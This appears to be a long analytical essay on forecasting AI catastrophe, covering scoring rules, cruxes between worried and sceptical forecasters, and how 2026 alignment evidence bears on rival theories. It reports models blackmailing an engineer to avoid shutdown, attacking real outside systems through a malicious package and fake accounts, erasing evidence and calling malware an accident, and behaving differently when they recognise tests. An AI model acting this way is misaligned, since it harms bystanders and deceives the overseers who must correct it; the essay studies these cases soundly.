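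The argument protects Yudkowsky's claim from near-term failures, but it also prevents near-term successes from supporting the claim. A forecaster's probability today has to equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Suppose someone puts the chance of catastrophe at 90% and would raise it to 95% after a certain event, which they think has a 50% chance of happening. They must then lower it to 85% if the event doesn't happen. If they would stay at 90% without the event, they can't raise their estimate when it happens.

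So anyone who dismisses near-term misses because the path is unpredictable can't cite near-term successes as support either. They can't count the 2 to 1 that Yudkowsky gained from the Mathematical Olympiad, or treat each surprising advance in AI as a sign that he was right. Their claim has to rest on the theoretical argument alone. This position is consistent, but it gives undecided readers no forecasting record to evaluate.

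A less absolute version would be easier to test. Spectators at a chess game usually see the stronger player win pieces before winning the game, even though they can't predict which pieces. If Yudkowsky's account of training is right, similar signs might appear before a takeover, and he could assign probabilities to them without claiming to know the order of events.

### What survival would prove

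Waiting for the outcome wouldn't help much either. Suppose one forecaster gives a 20% chance of human extinction by 2100 and another gives 0.12%. If people are still alive in 2101, the likelihood ratio favours the second forecaster by 0.9988/0.80, or about 1.25 to 1. Extinction would favour the first by 167 to 1, but no one would be alive to use that evidence. If the 20% is spread evenly over the 77 years from 2023, survival until 2030 favours the second forecaster by only 1.02 to 1.

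Extinction also undermines the scoring rule. Under the Brier score, a forecaster who gives extinction a probability of p gets a penalty of p² if it doesn't happen, but no one is left to apply a penalty if it does. The forecaster's best strategy is therefore to say zero, whatever they believe. A prize for accurate extinction forecasts, payable in 2101, would reward people for reporting less risk than they believe there is.

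Researchers have looked for cruxes, which are nearer-term questions whose answers would noticeably change someone's mind about the risk of catastrophe. If people who are worried about AI and people who aren't agreed that a question resolving by 2030 was a crux, they could learn something about who is right long before 2100.

### Eleven worried people and eleven sceptics

The most thorough search for such questions was an adversarial collaboration in April and May 2023, in which opponents worked together to find out why they disagreed. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, who describe the project in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 people worried about AI. They found the worried group through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and a wider search among AI safety researchers. They chose people who disagreed strongly,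 so the gap between the groups doesn't measure how far apart experts in general are.

The question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. This meant human extinction, or a collapse in which the world had fewer than a million people or an economy smaller than $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31. Participants debated online, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group. On these calls, they summarised each other's views and looked for cruxes. The organisers and participants came up with about 250 ideas for questions, and the organisers developed the most promising. Participants spent about ten minutes on each of most questions and about an hour on each of a few.

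The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of catastrophe rose from 0.10% at the start to 0.12% at the end, while the worried participants' median fell from 25% to 20%. The debate caused little of even this small change. Six worried participants lowered their estimates, and three of them said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to take AI seriously after the release of GPT-4.

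Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the result, because each group could list the other's main arguments much as the other group did. It also isn't unusual for opponents to finish such a project without agreeing. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* surveyed scholars who had taken part in one. About 34% described some change of belief, 24% described none, and 41% gave answers that the researchers classed as complicated.

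The table shows median answers to some of the questions that close by 2030. In each cell the worried group's figure comes first.

| Event by 2030 | Chance that it happens | Risk of catastrophe if it does | Risk if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR or a similar group finds that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and evade shutdown | 25% / 1% | 25% / 1% | 22.8% / 0.10% |
| Two major powers are formally at war for at least a year | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 0.20% | 18.9% / 0.12% |
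| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 0.10% | 32.4% / 0.10% |
| Most people who have studied it carefully accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 0.10% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
| AI solves new mathematical problems | 10% / 20% | 20% / 0.12% | 23.8% / 0.10% |
| The US government requires testing of AI before deployment | 80% / 10% | 21% / 0.10% | 21% / 0.10% |

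The last row shows why a clear result in a forecasting contest may reveal nothing about catastrophe. The worried group's forecast will beat the sceptics' by 8 to 1 if the United States requires testing by 2030, and the sceptics' will win by 4.5 to 1 if it doesn't. Few questions in this dispute would separate the two camps so sharply. Yet the median member of each group said the answer would not change their estimate of the risk, and said the same about whether American economic growth would average at least 4% a year.

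Neither group expected progress in mathematics to change its view of the danger much either, though the sceptics thought such progress more likely than the worried group did. AI's gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025 surprised most forecasters in the 2022 tournament, but the participants in this study had already indicated that such news would not settle their argument.

The best crux was the question about METR, then called ARC Evals. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate it with a typical pair of opponents, a sceptic called Blake and a worried participant called Yael.

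| | Yael | Blake |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of catastrophe by 2100 | 22.9% | 0.20% |
| Chance that testers find the dangerous abilities | 31.5% | 15% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they do | 30.5% | 0.22% |
| Chance of catastrophe if they don't | 19.4% | 0.196% |

If the testers do find the abilities, Yael becomes more worried and Blake's view hardly changes, so the gap between them grows from 23 percentage points to about 30. If the testers don't, the gap shrinks to about 19 points. Rosenberg and colleagues weight the two cases by a compromise between Yael's and Blake's probabilities, and calculate that learning the answer should close about 5% of the gap on average, or roughly one percentage point.

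Even that one point depends on whose probability they use. With Yael's 31.5%, the expected gap stays at 22.7 points, because she can't expect her own view to move in a particular direction. With Blake's 15%, it falls to about 20.9. The expected narrowing comes almost entirely from Blake's belief that the testers will probably find nothing and that Yael will then worry less, so someone as worried as Yael has no reason to expect the crux to bring the two sides together.

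Both groups would learn most from seeing people they trust change their minds. The most informative question for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried, and for the worried group it was whether alignment researchers would become less worried. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their estimates either way. On average, this question would push the groups further apart, because the researchers would probably not become less worried, and the worried group would then become more worried while the sceptics stayed where they were.

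The groups were closer on longer-term questions. The median sceptic gave a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outperform people in more than 95% of economically relevant kinds of mental work, against 88% for the worried group. Over the next thousand years, the sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would cause extinction, the loss of half the population or a severe fall in human well-being, against 40% for the worried group. But the worried group's median date for AI replacing humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450, a difference that events by 2030 could do little to settle.

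In *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (*Risk Analysis*, 2025), Rosenberg and colleagues also trace the dispute to the kinds of evidence each side accepts. The sceptics start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrust arguments with many steps. The worried group starts from what happened to other large animals when humans arrived, and is more willing to rely on theory.

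### How two people can learn from the same event and still disagree

A good crux can leave a dispute unresolved. Suppose a worried forecaster puts the chance of catastrophe at 10% and the chance of a crux, such as testers finding that AI can evade shutdown, at 30%. If the crux occurs, the forecaster will raise their estimate to 20%. If it doesn't, they have to lower it to 5.7%, because the two possible estimates, weighted by their probabilities, must average to the current 10% (0.3 × 20% + 0.7 × 5.7% ≈ 10%).

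A sceptic who puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1% would raise it to 0.5% after the same event. They can't also give the event a 30% chance, because 0.3 × 0.5% is 0.15%, which is already more than 0.1%. They can consistently give it at most 20%. A sceptic who gives it 5% would lower their estimate of catastrophe to about 0.08% if the event doesn't happen.

| | Now | If the crux occurs | If it does not |
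|---|---|---|---|
| Worried forecaster | 10% | 20% | 5.7% |
| Sceptic | 0.1% | 0.5% | 0.08% |
| Gap in percentage points | 9.9 | 19.5 | 5.6 |
| Ratio between them | 100 | 40 | 72 |

The sceptic's estimate becomes five times as high, while the worried forecaster's doubles, and both have responded sensibly. Yet the gap in percentage points has almost doubled. The estimates are closer only as a ratio, with the worried forecaster's now 40 times the sceptic's, down from 100 times.

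Several such events could move the sceptic further. Each multiplies the sceptic's odds by five, so three independent surprises of the same strength would raise the sceptic's probability from 0.1% to about 11%, above the worried forecaster's starting estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues didn't ask how participants would respond to several cruxes at once, so the effect of a group of questions may exceed their figure of 5% for the best single question. But the surprises are unlikely to be independent. If AI can evade shutdown, it can probably do several other alarming things too, and the sceptic would be right to treat three related surprises as little more than one.

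### Measuring how much a question is worth

The researchers' measure of a crux is its value of information, which is how much better a log score someone expects to get on the catastrophe question after learning the answer to the crux. In symbols, let H(p) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p). This is the penalty that a forecaster who believes p expects under the log score, and it is largest at 50%. If the crux has probability c, and the forecaster will move from p to p₁ if it occurs and to p₀ if it doesn't, then

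value of information = H(p) − c·H(p₁) − (1 − c)·H(p₀)

Dividing by H(p) gives the share of the forecaster's uncertainty that the answer should remove. Learning for certain whether the catastrophe would happen would remove 100%. For the worried forecaster in the example, H(10%) is 0.325 and the expected penalty after the crux is 0.303, so the crux removes about 7%. That is good by the standards of the adversarial collaboration, where half of the worried participants had no question that would remove more than about 5% of their uncertainty. The measure takes probability into account, so an event that would terrify everyone can have a low value if hardly anyone expects it.

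In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) used this measure to test whether interviews could produce better questions than the ones people already forecast. A conditional tree is a diagram of events that would raise or lower the probability of a final outcome, in this case AI reducing the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The researchers interviewed 21 experts and three superforecasters for about an hour each. They asked each person for events that were at least 10% likely at their point in the tree and would substantially change that person's estimate, and offered $1,000 to those whose interviews led to the most valuable questions.

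The team wrote 75 questions from these interviews. Eight superforecasters then estimated how likely each event was and how it would change their view of extinction risk. For comparison, they did the same for ten of the most popular AI questions on two forecasting platforms. Among questions closing by 2030, those from the interviews were on average nine times as informative, a difference that would arise by chance about one time in 40. Among questions closing between 2050 and 2070, the interview questions were 11 times as informative, but the difference was not statistically significant.

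Even with a ninefold improvement, the questions remain only slightly informative. The most informative of the popular questions removed 0.28% of the sceptical superforecasters' uncertainty about catastrophe. The best interview question for 2030 removed 3.55%. It asks whether AI systems will shut people out of ordinary life on a large scale, for example by freezing assets that affect at least 1% of a country's population for more than a year. The best question overall removed 6.34%, but it asks about something that would already be a disaster, in which AI causes large numbers of deaths and the authorities respond ineffectively.

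The study was small, and its participants made many of these judgements in under a minute. All the experts who rated questions were very worried about AI and all the superforecasters were fairly sceptical, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the groups preferred different questions because of their training or their prior beliefs. The superforecasters preferred questions about actual harm. The experts also valued questions about whether developers had succeeded in aligning AI, which came up less in the popular questions than in the experts' interviews. If that pattern holds in larger samples, the forecasting platforms have been collecting thousands of predictions on questions from which their best forecasters would learn almost nothing.

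### Faster research and what follows from it

A third project came closer to finding an effective crux, though for a different dispute. In a 2025 pilot study with the Forecasting Research Institute, METR asked eight people experienced in forecasting AI and ten superforecasters whether AI progress would become three times as fast. That meant "effective compute" growing as much in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018. Effective compute counts better algorithms as if they were extra computing power. If a company doubles its computing power and finds algorithms that need half as much, its effective compute quadruples.

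The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. When the participants imagined that AI had done better than human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median rose to 20.5% and the superforecasters' to 18%, so the gap shrank from 12 points to 2.5. They would have learned little from high scores on the day-long research tasks in RE-Bench, because many already expected AI to reach those scores by 2027.

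The study also covered four extreme events, such as world energy consumption doubling or halving in a year. For every event, the experts' median estimate was above 18% and the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. When participants assumed that AI progress had become three or even ten times as fast, both groups raised their estimates by similar proportions and stayed far apart. The experts mostly thought that such an acceleration would mean artificial general intelligence had arrived and would transform the physical economy. The superforecasters were divided on whether it would have arrived, and they thought physical obstacles and human intervention would limit the effects.

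With 18 participants, these figures are only suggestive, but they fit the adversarial collaboration, where the groups disagreed more about AI's effects on the world than about its future capabilities. They are also relevant to METR's later estimate that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before. If that estimate rises to three times as fast and everyone accepts it, there will be much less disagreement about acceleration, but the disagreement about catastrophe will probably continue.

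Faster economic growth could even make some people more worried about catastrophe and others less. Rosenberg and colleagues asked their 22 participants how they would react if the world economy grew by more than 15% in a single year before 2070. Ten said they would become more worried, eight said less worried, and four said they would not change their estimates. Some thought such growth would show that AI was powerful enough to be dangerous, while others thought it would show that people had learned to control it. People in both the worried and sceptical camps gave each answer. The camps have to say which result would support which side before anyone treats a forecast as a test of the danger.

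### Are the probabilities fit for policy?

Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not use probabilities of extinction. In *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that a forecaster has only three ways to justify a probability to a sceptic, and that all three fail for extinction by AI.

A forecaster can estimate a probability by counting similar past events, as insurers do with car accidents. For extinction by AI, people have tried counting extinct animal species, industrial revolutions and deadly accidents, but none of these show whether developers will build a superintelligence or lose control of it. A forecaster can also calculate a probability from a reliable theory. Astronomers do this for asteroids because they know how the frequency of impacts falls with size and can work out how large an asteroid would have to be to ruin the world's harvests. Nobody has a comparable equation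 for AI companies and governments. That leaves personal judgement, which Narayanan and Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers". A good record might justify trusting someone's judgement, but Narayanan and Kapoor deny that any available record tests skill at forecasting extinction.

The estimates vary as widely as one would expect if this argument is right. In the 2022 tournament, a quarter of the AI experts gave at least a 12% chance of extinction by AI by 2100, while half the superforecasters gave 0.38% or less. Officials may also not know what the numbers mean. When Lina Khan chaired the US Federal Trade Commission, she put the chance of doom at 15% and called herself an optimist.

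Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the estimates are too high because people who think AI could change everything are more likely to work on it, and people who fear extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They add that the log score gives an infinite penalty for ruling out something that happens, so an uncertain forecaster has reason to choose a number near the top of their range. This may well affect rare-event forecasts that people can score, but it should not affect forecasts of extinction, because no one would be left to impose the penalty. A forecaster who cared only about their score would have reason to give extinction too low a probability.

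Tetlock argues that events which look unique usually belong to some broader class. When people were forecasting whether Greece would leave the euro, no country had ever done so, but countries had left other international agreements and been forced to change currencies. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this argument for politics but reply that extinction by AI is much less like any past event. They are probably right, and that is a reason to treat estimates of extinction risk as tentative.

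A stronger reply is that officials who refuse to estimate the risk still have to choose a policy, and doing nothing treats the risk as small. A reader of the newsletter pointed out that uncertainty can support action as well as inaction. Narayanan and Kapoor also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, which is itself a claim about how likely extinction is under different policies. They answer that the burden of proof should fall on those who want to limit people's freedom, because a democratic government has to be able to justify its restrictions to people who disagree. A person could accept that argument whatever they thought of the probabilities, because it is about who should have to persuade whom.

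One of the sceptics in the adversarial collaboration thought the exact probability mattered less than either side supposed. This participant saw no reason for governments to respond differently to a 1% and a 25% chance that 60% of humanity would die, since "both forecasts easily cross the threshold" for action. Whether this reasoning holds depends on how low the lower forecast is. Suppose a safety rule would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills all eight billion people. If the risk is 20%, the rule would save 160 million lives on average. If it is 0.12%, the rule would save 960,000, which would still justify spending a lot of money. If it is one in a million, which Narayanan and Kapoor do not rule out, the rule would save 800.

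An inexpensive rule could therefore be worthwhile across most of the range, while a worldwide halt to AI development might be justified at one end and very harmful at the other. The numbers matter most for the most drastic policies, which is where Narayanan and Kapoor distrust them most. The calculation also needs an estimate of how much the rule would reduce the risk, which an overall probability of doom doesn't provide. Another reader of the newsletter noted that this is harder to estimate for AI than for asteroids. An astronomer can calculate the risk if people do nothing, but AI exists only because people build it, and they try to make it controllable as they go.

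Narayanan and Kapoor see a use for forecasts of AI's abilities and economic effects, where a forecaster can build a relevant track record. A government that followed their advice would collect forecasts that can be scored, but would not claim that they show the probability of extinction.

### Scoring forecasts against other forecasts

Reciprocal scoring is meant to reward careful forecasts when the outcome won't be known in time to score them. The organisers ask two groups of skilled forecasters the same question and pay each person according to how closely they predict the other group's median. If the other group's members are capable and trying hard, the best guess about their median should be whatever the evidence supports, so each forecaster has a reason to study the evidence.

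Researchers tested the method on questions such as the effects of Covid-19 policies. According to AI as Normal Technology, the method produced forecasts as good as those from ordinary scoring. The organisers of the 2022 tournament used it for their long-range questions.

The method works only if effort brings people closer to the truth and they have no easier way to guess what others will say. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt both conditions for extinction by AI. They see little evidence for a diligent forecaster to find, and the tournament's medians are now public. Suppose a superforecaster studies the question for a month and concludes that the chance of extinction is 5%, but expects the other group's median to stay near the published 0.38%. If the penalty is the squared distance, in percentage points, from that median, they can expect a penalty of about 21 for answering 5% and almost none for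 answering 0.38%. Everyone else can reason the same way, so the old median stays in place even if half of them privately think it is wrong. In a group that shared an exaggerated fear, the same rule would preserve a median that was far too high.

The organisers also have to choose which group's median the forecasters must predict. Superforecasters who predict the median of other superforecasters earn money for agreeing with people who think as they do, while predicting the worried experts' median rewards them for understanding an opinion they may think is mistaken. The participants in the adversarial collaboration could already summarise their opponents' arguments, so many might predict the opposing median well without changing their own estimates. A high reciprocal score shows that a forecaster knows what a particular group believes, but the camps disagree about which group to believe.

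*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a plan for forecasting tournaments on threats to humanity, would keep "rigorous accountability for short-term accuracy" alongside other methods. This would at least remove careless forecasters from the groups whose median forecasts are used for scoring. But a group of careful forecasters with excellent records on three-year questions can still all make the same mistake about 2100, and reciprocal scoring would then reward them for it.

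## What can theories of alignment be asked to predict?

Scored forecasts about AI have mostly concerned its abilities, computing power and revenue, while alignment theories make claims about how training affects behaviour. But alignment theorists published such claims years before there was much evidence about them, and researchers collected a lot of that evidence in 2026.

### What four texts implied in advance

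In *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019) asked what might happen if training produced a system with its own objective. They imagined training an agent to reach the doors in a series of mazes where every door happens to be red. The agent might learn to look for doors or for red things, and during training nobody could tell which. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, an agent that had learned to look for red things would skilfully find its way to the red objects instead of the doors. They called such an agent pseudo-aligned. They were particularly worried about a deceptive form of pseudo-alignment, in which a system understands what its developers want and goes along with it only because that serves some other objective.

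Christiano told a two-part story in *What failure looks like* (2019). In the first, machine learning makes people better at getting whatever they can measure, and the world slowly goes wrong because the measures aren't what people care about. In the second, training produces patterns of behaviour that tend to expand their own influence, and these eventually cause sudden breakdowns.

Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) lists reasons to expect that AGI will kill everyone. One is that developers can only train a system where its mistakes are survivable, while a powerful system will have to act in dangerous situations unlike any in its training. He expected a system's abilities to carry over to those situations better than its good behaviour would.

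Belrose and Pope argued almost the reverse in *AI is easy to control*. They thought human values were simple enough for a system to learn before it became dangerous. In a critical reply, *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes (2023) reports that they put the risk of human extinction from AI at 1%.

| Text | Date | Probability | Condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hubinger and colleagues, 2019 | None | None | Training produces a system with its own objective |
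| Christiano, 2019 | None | None | People rely on machine learning to pursue what they can measure |
| Yudkowsky, 2022 | None | No figure, but he wrote as if nearly certain | Someone builds AGI with anything like present methods |
| Belrose and Pope, 2023 | None | 1% for extinction | Developers can still inspect and alter the whole network |

None of these writers said how often a trained model would misbehave, in what circumstances or by when. The only number they gave is for extinction, and if that happened, no one would be alive to score the forecast.

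The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022) is more definite. It sets a deadline of 2070 and divides the argument into separate conditions. The first is that it becomes possible and affordable to build AI that makes and carries out plans and outperforms the best people at tasks such as research and military strategy. But 2070 is too far away to help anyone choose between theories now, and most of the claims that could be checked sooner are again about capabilities.

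### Training that carries over and training that doesn't

In tests using fictional scenarios in 2025, Anthropic's Claude models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several ways of training such behaviour out of an older model, Claude Sonnet 4. Without extra training, the model misbehaved 22% of the time when given staged opportunities to blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime.

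The obvious remedy was to train the model on about 10,000 examples of an AI resisting very similar temptations, but that only reduced the rate to 15%. When the AI in the examples also gave good reasons for resisting, the rate fell to about 3%, and with nearly three times as much data it fell to about 1%. Most surprisingly, the researchers got equally good results with about one twenty-eighth of the data by training the model to give thoughtful advice to users who faced ethical dilemmas of their own. The AI faced no temptations in these examples.

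Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on temptations like those in the test, and its blackmail rate was close to zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 did. A developer who looked only at the blackmail rate would have missed this problem.

In December, Lindsey (2026) gave a gloomier summary in *Interpretability team priorities update*, on behalf of the Anthropic team that studies what happens inside models. He wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with Kutasov and colleagues' earlier results, which included both methods that carried over and methods that didn't. But a reader can't tell from either text how often future training will carry over.

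### Attacks on real people and companies

Evidence also came from outside the laboratory that year, mostly by accident. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which its models broke into other organisations' systems during cybersecurity exercises. In each exercise, a model had to find a hidden piece of data on a target machine. It was told it had no internet access, but a setup error had left it connected.

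In the worst incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python programmers install software. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database. In its reasoning, the model repeatedly described its surroundings as a simulation. Anthropic reran the model from points midway through the incident, with stronger evidence that the internet was real. The model then acknowledged possible harm more often, but it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

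Claude Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that its target was a real company but wrongly assumed that it was allowed to attack because the company shared a name with the fictional target. When researchers added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had its own incident in July after deliberately giving the models internet access. Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer into accepting it. The Record reports that when someone identified the malware, the model rewrote the code's history to remove the evidence and called the malware an accident. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions in nine of the model's 43 runs.

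Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026) then looked for evidence that would make the model stop. They simulated the moment before the attack and edited the model's summary of its work so far to make it clearer that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. When asked directly after about four edits, the model usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope, but it still attacked in every run, even after 16 edits. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five of the six other models in this experiment also frequently attacked in situations where they answered that attacking would do harm.

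### Why every camp can claim these results

A pessimist can point out that Mythos 5 gave the right answer about the attack and attacked anyway. We would expect this if training teaches a system what people approve of without making it care. Anthropic had also been using the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* for some time before it released Mythos 5, so those methods evidently didn't prevent this behavior.

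An optimist can reply that a small amount of good advice almost eliminated blackmail, and that the attacks became rarer once developers knew about them. In Anthropic's simulation of the PyPI incident, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1. Anthropic also found that adding more alignment exercises to training reduced the biased reasoning behind the attacks.

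Christiano can note that the models were single-mindedly pursuing what the exercise measured. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in its four incidents, so the incidents fit the first part of Christiano's story better than the second. Hubinger and his co-authors can cite Sonnet 4.5, which resembled the agent that had learned to look for red things. But Hubinger's worry doesn't depend on current models behaving badly. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), he called most of them "pretty well aligned" and said that he was still very worried about future ones.

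These explanations are all reasonable, but published probabilities would have limited how much each camp could gain from them. Suppose that in 2025 someone had asked for the probability that training on advice alone would reduce blackmail and similar behaviour below 5%. If the optimists had said 60% and the pessimists 20%, the result would favour the optimists by 3 to 1. If the pessimists had also said 60%, because they thought present models were weak enough to train, it would favour neither camp. Without published probabilities, pessimists can now claim that they would have said 60%, and optimists can make similarly favourable claims about what they would have predicted for the attacks.

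### Can the case for doom be falsified?

In *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) mostly blame the pessimists for this. The three founded the AI company Mechanize and write that its critics say its work will destroy the world. They argue that the theory in Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* is "functionally unfalsifiable" if it makes predictions only about future superintelligence and no testable ones about earlier systems. They also complain that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't foresee how easily developers would make language models friendly, then said their theory had always allowed for it.

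In an online appendix, Yudkowsky and Soares listed six kinds of bad behaviour, such as Claude blackmailing people and the chatbot Grok calling itself "MechaHitler", and wrote that these look just like what a theory of "alien drives" predicts. Barnett and colleagues answer that every item is distinctly human, since Hitler, for example, was human, and so better fits a theory of human drives. But people do almost everything, so human drives could explain a helpful chatbot and a blackmailing one equally well. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues have since described models that, in simulations, secretly changed code, helped users commit fraud and coached whistleblowers. The theory of human drives seems to rule out none of the behaviours on such lists.

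Barnett and colleagues make a second charge that fits badly with the first. They think Yudkowsky and Soares's theory would most naturally predict AIs plotting to kill everyone, but people rarely if ever catch AIs doing this. If they're right, the theory has failed a test and can't be unfalsifiable. Yudkowsky and Soares deny that their theory predicts this. They argue that companies train models to sound friendly, so friendliness is weak evidence about a model's aims. Barnett and colleagues compare this to suspecting that a coworker who brings in home-made cookies plans to poison the office. The comparison is a little unfair, since people know from long experience that very few coworkers are poisoners, but have no such experience of powerful AI.

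A pessimist can consistently treat a model's good behaviour as weak evidence and its misbehaviour as strong evidence. Suppose pessimists expect a model to pass a behavioural test 95% of the time and optimists expect 99%. A pass favours the optimists by only 1.04 to 1, while a failure favours the pessimists by 5 to 1. Even so, about 40 independent passes would cancel out one failure. Pessimists who weigh evidence this way have to state the 95% beforehand and then count the passes.

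One defender of the case for doom, commenting on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of Barnett and colleagues' essay, objected to the idea that only empirical evidence counts and noted that Yudkowsky had anticipated that idea years ago. The objection is fair for arguments in general, but it doesn't help an undecided reader judge how much to trust the argument for doom. Other defenders say that a theory doesn't have to involve alien motives to be frightening, because a selfish human with superhuman intelligence would be dangerous too.

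A better reply is that two theories which predict the same events are equally hard to test. If pessimists and optimists both expect friendly models until superintelligence arrives, friendly models don't support the optimists any more than the pessimists. This follows from how likelihood ratios work. The charge of unfalsifiability therefore applies to Belrose and Pope's 1% estimate as well, but both sides still need to look for events on which their predictions differ.

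The most important disagreement is over how much developers can learn from weaker systems. Yudkowsky and Soares hold that developers will get only one try with a system strong enough to kill everyone, so success with weaker systems proves little. Barnett and colleagues expect many intermediate stages, in which AIs can resist control in some circumstances but not others, and developers can find and fix problems. Their view implies that misbehaviour should usually become rarer from one version to the next, which can be checked. It did become rarer from Mythos 5 to Mythos 5.1. But UK AISI reports in *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra carried out such attacks more often than its predecessors GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol.

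### Models that recognise tests

Both of those trends are hard to interpret, because a model may behave differently when it recognises a test. Suppose a model attacks in 40% of the runs in which it doesn't notice the test, and never attacks when it does notice. If it notices 10% of the time, testers will observe an attack rate of 36%. If its successor notices 80% of the time but otherwise behaves the same way, they will observe a rate of 8% and may conclude that the new model is much safer.

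Something like this may be happening. In Järviniemi and colleagues' experiments, Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked, but it also seemed to write more often that it might be in an alignment test, which the researchers think may partly explain the improvement. Counting such remarks isn't enough to correct for the problem, because a model can suspect a test without mentioning it in its reasoning. Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* reports that an earlier model, Mythos Preview, did this in about 29% of transcripts, which Anthropic's researchers found by examining its internal activity.

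Recognising a simulation can also make a model attack more freely, because nobody will be hurt, as a person might in a video game. When Anthropic tested Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in its simulation, they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their environment was simulated. GPT-6 Astra recognised simulations so often that Järviniemi and colleagues left it out of part of their study. Astra's higher attack rate could therefore reflect worse alignment, better detection of simulations or both.

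A judge can at least report how much the attack rate depends on the model recognising the test. If a model recognises the test in 60 of 100 runs and attacks in none of them, but attacks in 12 of the other 40, the observed rate is 12%. Among the 40 runs in which it didn't recognise the test, the rate is 30%. If it would also have attacked in all of the other 60 had it not recognised the test, the true rate would be 72%. A judge shouldn't use these data to resolve a question about whether the rate is above 25%.

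Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that testers treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when a model has stated that it is in a simulation. That is sensible when deciding whether a model is safe to release, but a judge comparing theories has to be more even-handed. If the judge counted every attack and dismissed every refusal as faked, the pessimists would win whatever the models did.

### Five draft questions

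The questions below are about what training does, and none is meant as a crux in the debate over catastrophe. The directions of the camps' predictions are inferred from their published work, so each camp would need to correct them and supply its own probabilities before anyone ran the tests.

Theories of alignment could first be asked to predict whether a named failure becomes more or less common as models become more capable, if the training method stays the same. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures that public benchmarks can measure, including deception. A judge could apply their best method against deception to four sizes of one openly available model, then measure how often each lies in long tasks unlike those in the training data. The question would resolve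 "yes" if the largest model lied at least five percentage points more often than the smallest. Yudkowsky's theory implies "yes", because abilities should improve faster than good behaviour, and Belrose and Pope's implies "no". Christiano's also implies "yes" if the tasks reward success and nobody measures honesty during training. Hubinger and colleagues' theory implies "yes" only if larger models are more likely to have objectives of their own.

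The agents' best methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger than the one they had trained, which slightly favours "no". If Yudkowsky gave "yes" 60% and Belrose and Pope gave it 15%, a "yes" would favour him by 4 to 1 and a "no" would favour them by about 2 to 1. They would probably dispute what counts as the same method, since a larger model may need more data to learn the same thing. The choice of failure also matters, because in UK AISI's tests Mythos Preview never started to sabotage safety research on its own, but it continued sabotage already under way about twice as often as the older Opus 4.6.

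Another question could test whether the effect of training on ethical advice carries over from conversation to long tasks. An outside laboratory would train one copy of a model on ethical advice and another on the same amount of ordinary conversation, then run both through the 100 simulated cybersecurity exercises that Järviniemi and colleagues built. The question resolves "yes" if the copy trained on advice attacks outsiders at most half as often as the other copy. Belrose and Pope should expect "yes". Yudkowsky should expect "no", or at least a much smaller improvement than in the blackmail tests. So should Christiano, because the exercises reward only success. Hubinger and colleagues' prediction would depend on whether the model learns to care about the people affected or only to talk about dilemmas. People would probably argue about whether the exercises were new to the model, because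 the incidents have been in the news and later models will have been trained on the coverage.

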